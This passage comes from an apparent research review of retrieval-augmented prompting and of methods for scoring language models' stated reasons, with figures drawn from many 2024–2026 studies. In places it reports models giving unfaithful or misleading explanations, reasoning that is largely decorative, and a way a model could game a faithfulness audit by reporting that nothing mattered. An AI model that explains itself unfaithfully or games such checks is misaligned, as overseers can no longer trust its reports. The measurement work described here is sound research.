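Giving a model its own facts in the prompt made no real difference to its score. Without added facts, the original Qwen scored 35.3 and the original Llama 28.1. Facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised the scores of all four models by 13 to 15 points, enough for the original models to beat the reasoning-tuned models that had no added facts. The facts helped the reasoning-tuned models about as much as the original ones, so for these models the gains from added facts and reasoning training were cumulative.

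Li and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound. DeepSeek-R1 chose the facts while solving the same question, so its choice may hint at the right approach, even though a manual check of 300 sets of facts found no leaked answers. An ordinary knowledge base, which people write before they know the questions, would probably help less. The researchers also could not tell from this test whether the smaller models lacked the facts or had trouble recalling them.

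A further test suggests that recall is a large part of it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on mathematics alone, then extracted facts from their reasoning on science questions. The original models could answer questions about these facts about as well as the mathematics-tuned ones could, so the training had added little knowledge of science. Yet the original Qwen scored 63.7 per cent on a broad test of academic subjects when given these facts, compared with 59.0 per cent when given its own. Reasoning training seems to have made the models better at finding relevant facts they already had.

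### Too much knowledge

A prompt can contain too much knowledge, even when all of it is correct and relevant. In *Knowledge Distillation for Low-Resource Open-source Text-to-SQL Model*, Qiu and Chen (2026) studied text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. The model has to know, for example, that a table called "frpm" holds figures on free and reduced-price school meals. Language models and human experts checked the knowledge entries for each database, and a small classifier picked the ones most relevant to the question. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

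| Entries in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| 7 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 54.2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 |

Accuracy peaked at five or seven entries and fell at nine, where Qwen and Gemini did worse than with no entries. The differences are at most 2.5 points, and some may be noise, but all four models were less accurate with nine entries than with seven. Because the classifier adds entries in order of relevance, the later ones are less likely to apply to the question.

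The rare-case benchmark shows a larger effect with longer texts. The search found the source report among its top five for 82.9 per cent of the questions, so the earlier calculation predicts 71.6 per cent for MedGemma with five reports. It scored 59.8 per cent, lower even than with one report. GPT-5.2 scored less than two points below its prediction. OpenBioLLM, a medical model that accepts only about 8,000 tokens, dropped from 63.1 per cent with one report to 47.6 per cent with three. Three reports, at an average of 2,730 tokens each, would already fill its prompt. Strong models with room for long prompts can use a search that returns many reports, but small models need a more precise one.

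### What the model already knows

Small models should gain most from retrieval because their weights hold the least knowledge, and several results fit this. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion experiments. Retrieval raised the average score of the smaller Gemma 4 from 34.7 to about 49, but raised GPT-5.4's score much less. Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026), in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, found that small models gained most consistently from retrieved rheumatology guidelines, but the study used only ten cases and no significance tests.

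Very small models can still lose from retrieval because they handle passages badly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) divided questions into those that a model could answer alone and those that it could not. With ordinary retrieval, a seven-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the questions it had not known, and lost 51.2 points on the ones it had. It had known only 18.5 per cent of them, so the net effect was

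0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Even with the ideal passage, the model's accuracy fell by 41.6 points on questions whose answers it had known, though its overall accuracy rose by 4.2 points. For models below seven billion parameters, ideal passages were not significantly less harmful than ordinary ones, which suggests that any added text distracted the smallest models.

Telling a model to answer only from the supplied passages can cause a similar loss. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model under this instruction scored about six points lower with retrieval than with no passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model gave the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but answered "Not enough information" when the search failed to find the relevant passage. With true but irrelevant passages, it declined every question. A company that wants every answer to rest on its own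 documents may prefer this behaviour, but the company then gives up whatever the model already knows. The instruction also leaves a model vulnerable to false passages.

### Where curation matters most

The calculation for the seven-billion-parameter model works for any model. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone, f the share of its wrong answers that the added text corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the text spoils. The change in accuracy is

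(1 − a)f − as

so the text helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). On the Yale group's medical benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B was right 53.9 per cent of the time, so retrieval had to correct wrong answers at 1.2 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. GPT-5.4 was right 82.5 per cent of the time, which raises the required ratio to 4.7. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, it is 19.

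As models improve, the same careless search becomes more likely to do harm, unless the models also get better at ignoring irrelevant text. The evidence that they do is mixed. Irrelevant case reports did little harm to GPT-5.2, but on the medical benchmarks, ordinary retrieval harmed GPT-5.4 more than it harmed GPT-4o. With a strong model, removing weak passages helps more than adding further good ones.

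How much the remaining knowledge helps depends on whether the model already has it. Collections of textbook knowledge help less with each generation of models, but knowledge that pretraining missed, such as a rare case or an insurer's own contract wording, can still raise a strong model's score by 20 points or more. The largest gains in the Mayo Clinic review likewise came when a single authoritative document matched the question.

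For knowledge of this kind, completeness matters as much as accuracy, because the whole benefit is lost when the relevant information is missing. On the rare cases, most of the gap between ordinary and ideal retrieval came from reports that the search did not find, and a report missing from the collection would have the same effect. Where the model already knows the facts, the expert background in *SciPredict* suggests that curation can still help, to a smaller degree, by picking out the few that bear on a question. That gain was about three points, and a curator would have to select the facts separately for each kind of question.

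Kim and colleagues recommend testing a retrieval system against the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test whenever the model, the search program, the collection or the intended use changes. Repeating it matters because the effect of retrieval can change with the model. On the five benchmarks, ordinary retrieval made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but the same search lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points.

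## How can the quality of a model's stated reasons be measured?

A model's reasons are harder to score than answers that can be checked against a key, because a reason can be good in one respect and bad in another. Reasons also need to be scored separately from accuracy. *T-FIX* (2025), which examined whether models explain their predictions by the criteria that experts use, found no consistent link between how well explanations matched those criteria and how often the predictions were right.

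### Four properties

A model's stated reason can be plausible to a reader, grounded in the supplied text, faithful to what determined the answer, and in agreement with the answer. Agreement means that the reason, if true, leads to the answer the model gave.

An explanation can have any three of these properties and lack the fourth. Take an invented model that decides the bail case from earlier, in which a first-time offender has served fourteen months and faces at most three years. The model outputs 1 for release or 0 for custody, and gives a reason. Here are four invented versions of what happens, each with one property missing:

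- **Plausibility.** The prompt contains the old law, which has only the half-way rule. The model outputs 0 because the man has not served half of the maximum, and would output 1 if he had served twenty months. A bail lawyer would reject the reason because the law has changed.
- **Groundedness.** The search returns only the half-way rule. The model recalls the one-third rule from its weights, outputs 1 and gives that rule as its reason. It would output 0 if the man had served eight months. The reason is correct and determined the answer, but nothing in the prompt supports it.
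- **Agreement.** The prompt contains the whole section, and the model's reason is that the man has served more than a third and must go free. But it has the two codes the wrong way round and outputs 0. With eight months served it would output 1, so the rule still determines the answer.
- **Faithfulness.** The prompt contains the whole section, and the model outputs 1 and cites the one-third rule. In fact it releases everyone who has no earlier conviction, and would output 1 even if the man had served two months.

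Someone who has the prompt and the output can check groundedness and agreement. Judging plausibility also requires knowledge of the field, and testing faithfulness usually requires running the model again.

Papers on retrieval often use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with an example. A model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document that fits. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened by checking the citation.

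### Expert ratings

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask experts. In *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), three practising advocates rated explanations of predicted outcomes in Indian appeals, 25 from each of four models. They read the case document, the prediction and the explanation, then scored the explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, usefulness to a lawyer, and linking, which is how well the explanation connects the facts to the outcome. Linking is close to a measure of whether the reasons agree with the answer.

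Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the chance rate and 1 when it is perfect. The advocates reached 0.63 to 0.70 on the three scales.

Experts can also disagree a good deal. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts to grade six models' long answers to 413 executive decision problems, with two experts for each answer. To compare the experts' rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

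τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

When two experts ranked the same answers by preference, τ between their rankings was 0.34. If there are no ties, this means they put about 67 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher, at 0.43, when the rankings came from a checklist the question's author had written in advance. The grading took more than 4,000 hours, which explains why most studies of explanations use small samples.

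Ratings of explanations also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may convince a lay reader of a diagnosis when a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong. Ratings from people who could not spot an error are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

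### Text-overlap scores

Overlap scores compare an explanation with a reference that a person wrote. They are cheap, and many of the studies that compare prompting with fine-tuning report them. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the model's text. BLEU measures how many of the model's word sequences also occur in the reference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) gives the formula:

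BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the model's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, wₙ is the weight given to sequences of length n, and BP is a penalty for texts that are too short. The usual version uses sequences of one to four words, weighted equally.

An invented example shows what this misses. Suppose the reference is "He must be released because he has served more than one third of the maximum sentence." A model writes the same sentence with "half" in place of "third", which is false for a man who has served fourteen months out of thirty-six. Fifteen of the sixteen words match, as do 13 of 15 pairs, 11 of 14 triples and 9 of 13 four-word sequences, so

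BLEU = (15/16 × 13/15 × 11/14 × 9/13)^(1/4) = 0.82

Another model writes "Since fourteen months exceeds the twelve-month threshold for a first-time offender, the court should grant bail." This is correct, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. No two consecutive words match, so its BLEU score is 0.

In practice, too, overlap scores can disagree with expert ratings. In the study by Nair and Anish, Qwen2.5-7B had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4o mini on the larger set of appeals (7.06 against 3.24), but the advocates rated it lower for linking (3.29 out of 5 against 4.96). Arnal and colleagues found that expert scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with BLEU and 0.37 with ROUGE. An overlap score can show that a fine-tuned model has picked up the wording of its training examples, but it is poor evidence that the model's reasons have improved.

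### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The researcher gives it the question, the explanation, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score or a label. Judges can recognise a correct paraphrase, which overlap scores cannot, and they can grade thousands of explanations in a day.

However, LLM judges can share the faults of the models they grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the GPT family may give high scores to errors that GPT models generally fail to notice. Judges may also mistake fluent medical language for sound reasoning. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 8 of 49 studies had tested their judges for specific, named biases.

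How well judges agree with experts seems to depend on the question they have to answer. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked judges whether passages from human rights cases gave sufficient reasons for the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and they often contradicted one another on the same document. These figures are rough because the sample was 30 documents. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), judges answered a narrower question, whether a quotation supported a single claim, and their agreement with people was much higher, at 0.81 to 0.86.

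### Counting unsupported claims

The narrower question is the basis of the usual measure of groundedness. A judge splits the explanation into small factual claims and checks each one against a reference text. The unsupported-claim rate is then

unsupported claims / all claims

The text that a model's reasons are checked against should depend on what is being measured. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) checks the explanations of compressed medical models against those of the uncompressed model. It counts a claim as unsupported if the original explanation does not back it up, even though the claim may well be true. To measure groundedness, explanations must be checked against the text in the prompt.

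Zhang and colleagues show how much the standard for judging support matters. They gave fourteen models sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 questions. The models were told to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim in their answers. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a judge decided whether it supported the whole claim.

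Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of the claims and partly supported almost all the rest. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent. The supplied text therefore supported most of the claims, but many of the quotations the model chose were too short or incomplete. The lower figure matters to a doctor who reads only the quotations, while the higher one is closer to a measure of groundedness.

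The rate also gives all claims equal weight. An explanation with nine supported background facts and one unsupported reason for the decision has a rate of only 10 per cent, although the reason is the part that matters.

### Changing an input that the explanation names

The measures described so far examine only the text the model produced. To test faithfulness, researchers mostly change something and run the model again. If a model's reason for release is that the man has served more than a third of the maximum, changing his time served from fourteen months to eight should change the answer.

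In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put this into a formula. They divide the input x into factors, and define the influence of factor j as the probability that the answer M(x) changes when a random replacement v takes its place:

Δⱼ = P(M(x with factor j replaced by v) ≠ M(x))

The model reports its own estimate pⱼ of each factor's influence, between 0 and 1. With m factors, the score for these reports is

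1 − (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − Δⱼ)²

In their invented example, a model chooses between two job candidates and reports 0.1 for identity, 0.7 for lateness, 0.9 for the job requirements, 0.0 for experience and 0.3 for the wording of the question. In tests, only the requirements and the wording change the answer, so the true values are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors average 0.20, which gives a score of 0.80. A model that reported 0.5 for everything would score 0.75, only 0.05 lower.

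Tests of an explanation should also cover factors it doesn't name. Otherwise, a model that releases people partly because of their religion, but never mentions religion, would pass. Zhang and colleagues show that if testers mostly check the factors a model calls important, a model can also raise its expected score by reporting that nothing mattered. They recommend always checking some factors chosen without regard to the model's report.

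Changing one factor at a time also misses combinations. If either of two facts is enough for release, removing one leaves the answer the same, even though both reasons are sound.

The same approach works for citations. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to documents with no real connection to the claim, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12 per cent of cases if the document was random, and in 57 per cent if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it. This suggests that the model often attached citations by matching words, although the inserted phrase may itself have changed how the model worked.

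*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) evaluates compressed models with CC-SHAP, a method that does not edit the input. CC-SHAP estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. A large mismatch suggests that the explanation draws on different parts of the input than the answer does.

### Deleting reasoning steps

When a model reasons step by step before answering, researchers can edit the reasoning instead of the input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They then supply each step without the others, and sufficiency is the share of steps that bring back the original answer. The two combine into one score:

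score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a model writes six steps. Removing either of two steps changes the answer, and one step alone is enough to restore it. Necessity is 2/6 and sufficiency is 1/6, so the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.28. A score near 1 means that the answer depends on every step, and a score of 0 means that it doesn't depend on any particular one.

On medical exam questions, removing a step from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed its answer 1.7 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent of the steps were enough on their own to produce the answer. Removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 24.4 per cent of the time on the medical questions and 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five other tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models' reasoning is largely decorative.

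The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the model still sees the question in every version and can work out the answer afresh or fill in the missing step. High sufficiency may only mean that the question is easy for the model. Reasoning was clearly useful to Kimi K2.5, which solved 2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without it and 96 per cent with it, yet removing a single step changed the model's answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

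Reasoning can also contain several routes to the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 separate routes, which they consider implausible. But two complete routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting any one step leaves at least one route intact. Low necessity is therefore hard to interpret, though high necessity is good evidence that a model used its reasoning.

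### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Someone who reads that the man goes free because he has served more than a third should expect the model to keep a man in custody after eight months. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test with four steps:

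1. A model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data, one that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
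4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The result is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 100 per cent means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they misled the predictors. The measure is unstable when predictors are already accurate without explanations. At 95 per cent, one extra point of accuracy raises the NSG by 20 points.

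Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. NSG ranged by subject from 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes.

Some of this gain may not come from faithfulness, since any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor. To check, the researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. These produced an NSG of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. The models' own were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so they seem to contain some information that an outside model lacks. But the other models' explanations still produced most of the gain.

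Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 15 per cent of explanations from the smallest models and about 7 per cent of those from frontier models. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, saying it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, contradicting that explanation.

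Explanations can therefore show an average gain even when some are badly wrong. The main test also covers only yes-or-no questions about structured records, and Mayne and colleagues leave free-text answers as an open problem.

### Comparing a stated rule with the data

If a model gives an exact rule as its reason, a program can apply the rule and show what it implies. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 artificial tasks. In each task, the prompt contained 60 labelled points on a plane, arranged in a pattern such as circles, spirals or a checkerboard. The model predicted labels for a grid of new points and described the rule it used. The researchers drew the boundary that this rule implied and compared both it and the predictions with the true pattern.

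| Matched the true pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule | 6 |
| Predictions only | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations. The predictions there followed the pattern but the stated rule did not, so the rule can't accurately describe how the model predicted. The ten failures are ambiguous, because a model that follows a wrong rule and reports it accurately would also be counted among them. Comparing the stated rules directly with the predictions would settle this. The researchers also judged the matches by eye and tested the explanations of only one model.

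Another result from the study may explain the mismatch. Across the 20 tasks, the model's predictions matched those of a simple program that gives each new point the label of its nearest labelled neighbour 91 per cent of the time. A model that works in a similar way has no short rule to report, and may instead describe a neat shape that roughly fits the points. The same could happen when a developer puts solved cases in a prompt and asks the model to explain a prediction.

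### When the model can answer without the input

Faithfulness tests often give different results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to the same explanations of answers to common-sense questions, and their results differed on 48 per cent of the items on average. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly to see which test is right, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validity of such tests as an open problem.

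Herrewijnen and colleagues object more specifically to tests that remove part of the input, because a model may ignore the input and answer from its internal knowledge. They cite work in which models still predicted the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. If an explanation had named those words, they note, this result could mean that the explanation was false. It could also mean that the model used the words when they were present and relied on something else when they were removed.

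Deleting a passage from the prompt to test whether a model used it can mislead when comparing prompt knowledge with fine-tuning. Suppose a model cites section 479, and a tester deletes that section to see whether the answer changes. A general model that never learned the section's one-third rule should change its answer. A model fine-tuned on the statute may not, because its weights also contain the rule. The fine-tuned model would then look less faithful, even if it had read and applied the section exactly as the general model did. If the fine-tuned model had no statute in its prompt, the tester could not run this test.

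Changing the facts of the case is a fairer test. Both models get the number of months served from the prompt, and neither could have learned it in training. If both change their answer at about twelve months, both are applying something like the one-third rule. This doesn't show whether a model took the rule from the prompt or from its weights, so it tests the stated reason but not the citation.

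Testers also need to allow for noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. Testers can control for this by running the original prompt several times and by testing trivial edits to it. If a trivial edit changes the answer in 10 per cent of runs and a change to the months served changes it in 30 per cent, only the extra 20 points are evidence that the months mattered. Each model needs its own control, since fine-tuning may make answers more or less stable.

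## Do explanations improve when the prompt contains a knowledge base?

A model's explanations usually contain fewer invented claims when the prompt includes a relevant document, and readers can check the explanations against it. Experts' ratings improve less reliably, and some added texts lower them. Part of the measured improvement comes from the scoring, because graders often judge explanations against the supplied text.

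### Statutes and precedents in Indian appeals

Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, tested which legal texts help a model predict and explain the outcomes of appeals to the Supreme Court of India. Llama 3.1 8B had to label each appeal as rejected or at least partly accepted, and justify the label. The prompt contained either a summary of the whole judgment or only the facts of the case. The researchers then added the statutes cited in the judgment, the earlier judgments cited in it (precedents), or both. Legal experts rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness.

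One set contained only cases whose petitions all had the same outcome. A second set also included cases with mixed outcomes, which counted as accepted if any petition succeeded.

| Material in the prompt | Same outcome: accuracy (%) | Same outcome: expert score | Mixed set: accuracy (%) | Mixed set: expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 62.3 | 5.2 | 53.1 | 5.0 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.1 | 5.5 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
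| Summary and precedents | 61.7 | 4.6 | 57.5 | 4.4 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 64.7 | 5.4 | 65.9 | 5.2 |
| Facts | 51.1 | 4.5 | 53.7 | 4.6 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 50.6 | 3.9 | 52.6 | 4.1 |

A seventh set-up added similar past cases found by search, and its explanations scored 4.9 and 4.7. The table leaves it out because its published accuracy figures are the same as those for precedents, but with the two sets swapped, which is probably a copying error.

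For cases with a single outcome, the summary with statutes gave both the best predictions and the best explanations. In the mixed set, statutes and precedents together gave the best predictions, but the experts scored explanations written with statutes alone 0.1 points higher. The paper reports no significance test for that difference. Precedents alone raised accuracy in the mixed set by 4.4 points but lowered the expert score by 0.6, so a text can help a model predict while making its explanations worse.

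An example in the paper, a family dispute over property, suggests why. With precedents in the prompt, the model's explanation drifts into a list of candidates for a job, which must come from another judgment. With both statutes and precedents, the model labels the appeal as rejected but explains why it is accepted, and it also mentions the electoral process. The experts' scores ranged from 3.9 to 5.5 across set-ups, but BLEU, which measures word overlap, was 0.02 or 0.03 for all of them.

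The gains from statutes need a large qualification because the instruction for writing the summaries asked for the court's ruling, so the model often had the outcome in its prompt. In the example, when the model had only the summary, it justified rejecting the appeal partly by saying that the court had already dismissed it. In the set-ups that contain only the facts, which avoid this problem, adding the law lowered the expert scores by 0.5 to 0.6 points and did not improve accuracy. The statutes were also the ones the judges had cited, and a search before the ruling could not reliably find them. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a small model explains a known ruling slightly better when it also has the text of the statutes behind it.

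### Invented content in medical answers

The evidence is stronger for invented content. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer and took the reference answers from the guideline. Five models answered every question twice, once without help and once with five passages that a program retrieved from the 156-page guideline.

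Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers without being told which ones were written with passages in the prompt. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged answers for invented content if they contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up details.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Invented content without guideline (% of answers) | Invented content with guideline (% of answers) |
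|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28 | 4 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance, although models that start near the top of the scale have little room to improve. Invented content fell sharply in every model, from 42 to 4 per cent on average. Given the correct guideline section directly, DeepSeek scored 4.96 with no invented content, so better retrieval could remove some of the remaining errors.

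Answers also became shorter with the guideline, from 484 words on average to 264. A shorter answer makes fewer claims and so has fewer chances to contain a false one. After Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the accuracy gain (0.48 points) and a large reduction in invented content remained.

Three surgeons rated comprehensiveness in an earlier round that compared different systems, but the experiment itself did not measure it. In that round, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.13 out of 5, and four models without it scored 3.56 to 3.72. But another version of GPT-5, which searched the scientific literature instead of the guideline, scored 4.22. Access to the guideline therefore made less difference to comprehensiveness than to accuracy, for which the scores were 3.80 with the guideline, 3.50 with the literature search and 2.54 to 2.86 for the other four models.

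The surgeons' ratings are less reliable than they look. In the paired experiment, the researchers removed all citations to hide which answers were written with the guideline, but the surgeons still identified those answers 98.5 per cent of the time. Their average rating for the guideline version of GPT-5 also rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the retrieval logs and to Claude's flags for invented content. Claude's accuracy ratings agreed closely with the surgeons', perhaps because both prefer answers that sound like the guideline.

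The absolute rates of invented content also depend on the grader and the definition used. In the first round, the surgeons flagged only 1.3 per cent of Mistral's answers, while Claude flagged 36 per cent in the paired experiment. The comparison with and without the guideline is more reliable because the same grader applied the same definition to both.

In a similar paired test, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) had a model check 213 prescriptions with and without knowledge from the drugs' package inserts. The share of reviews with invented content also fell, from 19.7 per cent without that knowledge to 4.7 per cent with it. Such errors appeared only without the added knowledge for 33 prescriptions and only with it for one, a split very unlikely to arise by chance. Most of the remaining errors concerned drug interactions, often where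 a patient took several drugs and the inserts overlapped.

Fine-tuning can also reduce hallucinations. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* reports an average hallucination score of 2.3 for the original model, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.3 after fine-tuning, where lower is better. The difference between retrieval and fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

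### Keeping an explanation close to a textbook

A model adds material of its own even when the prompt contains the right document. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) measured how much in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They gave six models 90 popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, along with passages from a textbook on the relevant language, and required the models to cite a page for every statement. A program split each answer into clauses and calculated the share that closely matched a clause in the textbook.

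The median share of matching clauses was 22 to 40 per cent with retrieval, depending on the model, and 0 per cent without it, although the answers without it were correct. In one case GPT-4o recommended a tool for reading files, UTF8TextConverter, that the textbook never mentions. The percentages depend heavily on the similarity threshold for counting two clauses as a match. The researchers set it at 0.7, and found that nearly everything matched at thresholds well below two-thirds and almost nothing matched at 0.9.

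Sovrano and Bacchelli suspected that ordinary retrieval looks up only the question that the user asked, while a good explanation also answers questions that the user did not ask. Someone who asks what dependency injection is, for example, may first need to know what a dependency is. The model fills such gaps from its weights. Their method, called chain-of-illocution prompting, retrieves text for the unasked questions too:

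1. Before any user asks a question, a model goes through the textbook and writes questions that each paragraph answers. The Java book produced 40,737.
2. For each user question, a program picks 25 related questions from this collection and adds some simple ones of the form "What is X?"
3. It searches the textbook for passages that answer each one and drops any question without a supporting passage.
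4. It puts the best five questions and their passages in the prompt with the user's question.

This raised the share of matching clauses by about a third on average. Llama 3 8B gained most, from 33 to 55 per cent, while GPT-4o's gain could have been due to chance. By this measure, almost half of even the best model's clauses still came from outside the textbook.

The researchers recruited 220 people with programming experience and kept the ratings of 165, removing those who had rushed or given everything top marks. Each participant rated explanations of six questions from 0 to 10 for satisfaction, relevance and correctness, with the accepted Stack Overflow answer as a guide. The new method did not score significantly lower than ordinary retrieval on any of the three, and neither method scored significantly higher than the model with no textbook.

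The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the explanations were equally good, but it suggests that closeness to the textbook matters little to readers of answers to common questions. The researchers had removed the page references before showing the explanations, so participants' judgments could not reflect the benefit of being able to check them. By contrast, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, found that in the two studies that tested better prompts or retrieval, the answers became more usable and engaging but no more accurate.

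Staying close to the source can also cause errors. When the search missed the textbook's brief mention of "yourself", a Smalltalk operator, the smaller models wrongly told users that the operator did not exist. Larger models mostly avoided this mistake because they relied on what they had learned in training, but they also tended to match the textbook less.

### Counting mentions of evidence

The largest improvement is on a measure that counts mentions. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) describes a system for detecting fake online reviews. A small fine-tuned classifier decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to Llama 3.1 8B. The full prompt for Llama contains the three most similar reviews from a labelled database, the closest one's similarity score, and the fake ratio, which is the share of fakes among the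 20 most similar reviews. A "light" prompt leaves out the retrieved examples and similarity figures.

The grounding score is the share of explanations that refer to the retrieved figures or examples. Between the light prompt and the full one, it rose from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent on hotel reviews, from 0.5 to 100 per cent on reviews like those in the classifier's training data, and from 0 to 80.5 per cent on reviews of other kinds of product.

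The full prompt also instructs the model to mention the retrieved examples, the fake ratio and the distance in its reasoning, so the score mainly shows that Llama followed this instruction when it had such information to mention. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not show whether the explanations use the evidence correctly, and that they did not test the system with human moderators.

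Their prediction results show that the grounding score is a poor measure of reliance on the evidence. On the familiar kind of review, overall accuracy was 82.3 per cent with the light prompt and 82.4 with the full one. On hotel reviews it rose from 78.3 to 85.9 per cent, so the evidence probably did influence decisions there. The grounding score rose by about 99 points on both kinds of review. Accuracy is only a rough guide to reliance, since individual predictions can change without changing the total, but a useful measure of reliance should have given different results for the two.

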